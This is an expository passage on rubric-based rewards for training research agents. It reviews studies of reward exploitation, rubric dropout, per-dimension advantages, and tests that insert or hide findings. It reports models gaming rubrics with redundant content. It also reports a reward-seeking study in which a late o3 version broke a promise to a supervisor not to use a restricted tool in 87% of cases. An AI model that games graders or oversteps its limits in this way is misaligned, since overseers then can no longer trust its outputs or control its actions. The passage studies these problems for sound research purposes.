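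There are other reasons for caution. Judges working without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Someone who cared more about coverage might have preferred the trained model more often. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training configuration only once and didn't test whether changing the balance of criteria would have prevented the decline.

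### Changing how the rubric counts

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a new random selection of its criteria at each training step. They scored every rollout on a question against the same remaining criteria so that the rewards were comparable.

When Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model without dropping any criteria, its score from a stronger judge on a set of difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria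 were dropped.

This method wouldn't help report B, because A and B match the same points in any random half of the reference. The stronger judge also used rubrics, so its scores might not drop if reports lost true findings that the rubrics omit.

Even listing a quality in the rubric may not protect it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) grouped the criteria for chat answers into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. As the total reward rose, scores for communication style stagnated and scores for conciseness fell steadily. The model raised its total by listing irrelevant or redundant content that met other criteria.

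Adding one criterion for verified new findings to a long rubric could create the same problem, because the policy might gain more by covering familiar points than by looking for a new one.

Xia and colleagues solve this by calculating a separate advantage for each dimension and averaging them with equal weights. Suppose verified additions were one dimension and coverage of the reference another, and only one of eight rollouts contained a verified addition. That rollout would have an advantage of +2.65 for additions. Even if its advantage for coverage were −1, the average would be +0.82. But a false addition that the verifier accepted would raise the average just as much, so this method is risky with a weak verifier.

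Late in training, average scores on all four benchmarks were 1.9 to 9.0 points higher with equal weighting than with the ordinary rubric reward. The gain was smallest in medicine, where the original weights were the most balanced.

They also tested a way to reward qualities missing from the rubric. A second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores each answer. The program then removes the part of this score that the rubric scores already explain and rewards what remains. In principle, this could give B credit without a matching criterion. But a preference model that doesn't read sources might score an invented trial just as highly.

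### Learning what the grader wants

So far, the policy could be responding to rewards without any idea of how a grader works. A more capable model might form beliefs about what graders reward and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training.

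Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same version on documents containing opposite false facts. For example, one copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. If $f$ is the use of list comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

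In each condition, the user or another authority wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap. Comparing two copies also reduces the chance that a change is due only to reading a lot about list comprehensions. The average gap grew during o3's training, while the corresponding gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

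The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they implied that graders reward honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

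If a research agent learned in a similar way that graders count only expected findings, it might leave out the third migraine trial even when the user had asked for new evidence. This is a guess, because the experiments covered programming and honesty, and the trend appeared on only some tasks. The agent also doesn't see the reference report, so it would have to infer from its rewards, or from what it has read about graders, that new findings don't count.

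The same method could test this. Researchers could train one copy of an agent on documents in which graders reward only expected findings, and another on documents in which graders also reward verified new ones. In both sets, users would want the opposite of what the graders reward. If the second copy reported more new findings on the same questions, the agent would be following its beliefs about the grader.

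### Whether discovery can survive without payment

Nobody seems to have published a study that directly measures the effect on discovery by counting the true findings outside the reference at several points in training. Shao and colleagues, for example, compared fixed and evolving criteria using benchmark scores. The closest evidence is about how much agents search.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained agents on questions that require several linked facts but have one short answer. When they rewarded only the final answer, the number of tool calls fell, recovered slightly and then fell again. The agents had learned to guess the answer from the last few clues without checking the others.

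They then gave correct answers additional reward for each intermediate fact that the cited pages supported and that connected to the answer. This time, tool calls fell at first and then kept rising. On test questions that all the agents could solve, the agent cited an average of 3.8 pages before this training, 3.5 after training on answers alone and 4.3 after training with the additional reward.

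This fits the earlier calculation. A rollout that ran too long got a reward of 0, so if the answer was right, extra checking could lower the reward but not raise it. The experiment shows that rewards affect how thoroughly an agent checks known requirements. But because the intermediate facts all came from the question, it doesn't show whether rewards also affect the search for unexpected findings.

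A policy can also abandon a useful behavior for an alternative that gets no more reward. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on short questions and rewarded overlap with the known answer. A wrong answer and no answer both scored 0, and the policy increasingly gave no answer. They fixed this by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if a rollout contained no search and another 0.1 if it contained no answer. Average accuracy rose from 39.1% to 42.9%. So even under recall, which does not penalize additions, a policy might stop looking for them.

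The main counterargument is that a broader search also finds more reference points. Suppose the registry search leads one of the two B reports to a thirteenth reference point. Under recall, that report gets 0.65 and the other three get 0.60. The advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, so the average is +0.58 for B and −0.58 for A. Training now encourages the registry search, even though recall gives no credit for the third trial.

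F1 requires more of the search, which would have to find three more reference points along with the five additions for B to beat A. That would raise B's score to 30/43, or 0.698. With only two more, B would score 28/42, or 0.667, and still lose.

Some agents do search more as they learn. In *VGR-Searcher* (2026), which trains an agent to search for images as well as text, the average number of tool calls rose from 143.4 over the first ten updates to 174.7 over the last ten, while the average reward rose from 0.432 to 0.603. Searches and page reads also became more frequent in *O-Researcher*, although the reward included a capped bonus for making them. In *VideoSearcher*, useful searches increased despite penalties for unnecessary ones.

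*SciLENS* (2026), by contrast, reports that tool calls first fell, then rose to nearly 58 per question, and later fell again as the agent became more efficient. After training, the agent in *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) got better results and needed fewer calls to reach a correct answer, about 24 instead of 28 on one test and 37 instead of 40 on another. A fall in tool calls can therefore mean that the agent wastes fewer searches, and doesn't by itself show that it has become less inclined to look for something new.

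The link between broad search and coverage also looks fairly weak. Wang and colleagues compared reports on the same financial tasks in *RubricAtlas*. Agents that searched more tended to cover more of the required analysis, but the correlation was only 0.26 under one judge and 0.18 under the other. After they accounted for differences between agents and tasks, doubling the number of pages read was associated with about 0.8 more points out of 100 under the first judge and about 0.2 under the second, which was not statistically significant. These are comparisons between finished agents, so they don't show how much coverage an agent would gain by searching more.

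Even a strong link wouldn't protect every kind of discovery. If most references rely on well-known reviews, training on recall rewards reading another review more than checking a trial registry. The policy could also keep finding new evidence while searching for reference points but learn to leave it out of the report, because F1 and length penalties would lower the score for including it. Search counts alone wouldn't show that the report omits this evidence.

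### Testing a scoring rule by inserting findings

An evaluator can test a scoring rule before using it in training by making several versions of each report in a finished set. One version adds true and relevant findings, another adds false findings, and a third adds true but irrelevant facts. The additions should have the same length, style, position and citation format, so that the judge can't tell them apart by appearance. For the migraine report, a true addition might give the 9% figure for dizziness, while the matching false one might give 19%. The evaluator should also rescore the original report to see how much scores change by chance.

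A good rule should raise the score for true additions, lower it for false ones, and give irrelevant facts no credit. The earlier comparison of true and invented additions suggests that recall would fail this test and RACE might too. To test corrections, the evaluator could add a version of the report that replaces an outdated figure with the current one.

Fan and Yoon (2026) ran the reverse of this test in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 medical answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion, and GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each. In one version it removed the information or action that the criterion required, and in the other it kept that content but removed some generic statements.

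| Judge | Credit kept after removing required content | Credit kept after removing generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The judges noticed the difference but usually still gave credit when the required content was missing. For example, one criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lived, and the judge accepted a remark that guidelines vary by region. Such errors matter in training because correcting a single award can turn a rollout's advantage from positive to negative.

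They also complicate the insertion test. If the judge has already wrongly credited a report with discussing side effects, adding a true finding about dizziness can't raise the score on that criterion. An evaluator could avoid this by inserting findings only where people have confirmed that the original report lacks them and that the judge gave no credit. Fan and Yoon's solution is to have the judge rate whether the answer meets the criterion, contains the required content and has support for it, and to use the lowest of the three ratings as the score.

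Wang and colleagues also deleted content from 30 research reports. When they removed every passage that answered a chosen question, the average score on that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 under one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 under the other. Scores on questions that shared none of the deleted text changed about as much as they did when the judges regraded an unchanged report. Their method therefore responds to the missing analysis and not just to a shorter report. It's less clear how often the method misses smaller changes, because they tested it on only 27 of the target questions in the final rubric.

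The insertion test would probably need more reports than Wang and colleagues' padding test. Their uncertainty was about two points in either direction, and they could rule out only effects above about three points. A single addition can change a score by less than a point, so the insertion test may need to reduce the uncertainty to half a point. That would take about 480 reports if scores varied as much as in the padding test.

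### Testing the policy by hiding known findings

The insertion test shows what a scoring rule rewards. To find out what the policy learns from that rule, researchers could remove known findings from the training references and count how often the policy still reports them. Researchers already know that these findings are true and relevant, so they wouldn't need a verifier to recognize them.

The simplest version would remove five random points from each 20-point reference and use the other 15 for the reward. After training, the researchers would compare how well the policy covers the hidden and rewarded points. If they tested it on the training questions, it might cover the rewarded points better only because it had memorized them. New questions would avoid this, but because the points were removed at random, the researchers couldn't tell which points on a new question the policy had learned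 to ignore.

A better test would therefore hide a whole kind of finding, such as everything that appears only in trial registries. The researchers would train one policy with these findings in the references and another without them, then test both on new questions. Suppose the original model reports 40% of the registry findings and the policy trained with complete references reports 60%. If the policy trained without them also reports about 60%, it has learned to find them without being rewarded for them. If it stays near 40%, training hasn't taught it to look for such findings, and if it falls well below 40%, training has discouraged it from finding or reporting them.

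The hidden findings must stay out of the reward for the whole of training. Rubric Dropout doesn't ensure this, because a criterion it removes at one step can return at the next. Duplicate criteria could also keep a hidden finding in the reward. If two criteria ask for the same trial and the program independently hides each with a probability of 25%, it hides both only 6% of the time. In one version of dropout, Yang and colleagues group criteria with similar meanings and remove them together, and the same grouping would work here.

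Running the experiment with several rewards would also test the advantage calculation. The policy should report fewer hidden findings under F1 than under recall, and a small length penalty should have the most effect on questions where the rollouts cover nearly the same number of reference points. Rewarding verified additions should increase the number of hidden findings, provided the verifier marks enough of them correct.

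For each hidden finding that a report omits, the researchers should check whether the agent opened a page containing it. If it didn't, the policy may have stopped searching broadly. If it did, the policy may have learned not to report what it found, in which case more searching wouldn't help.
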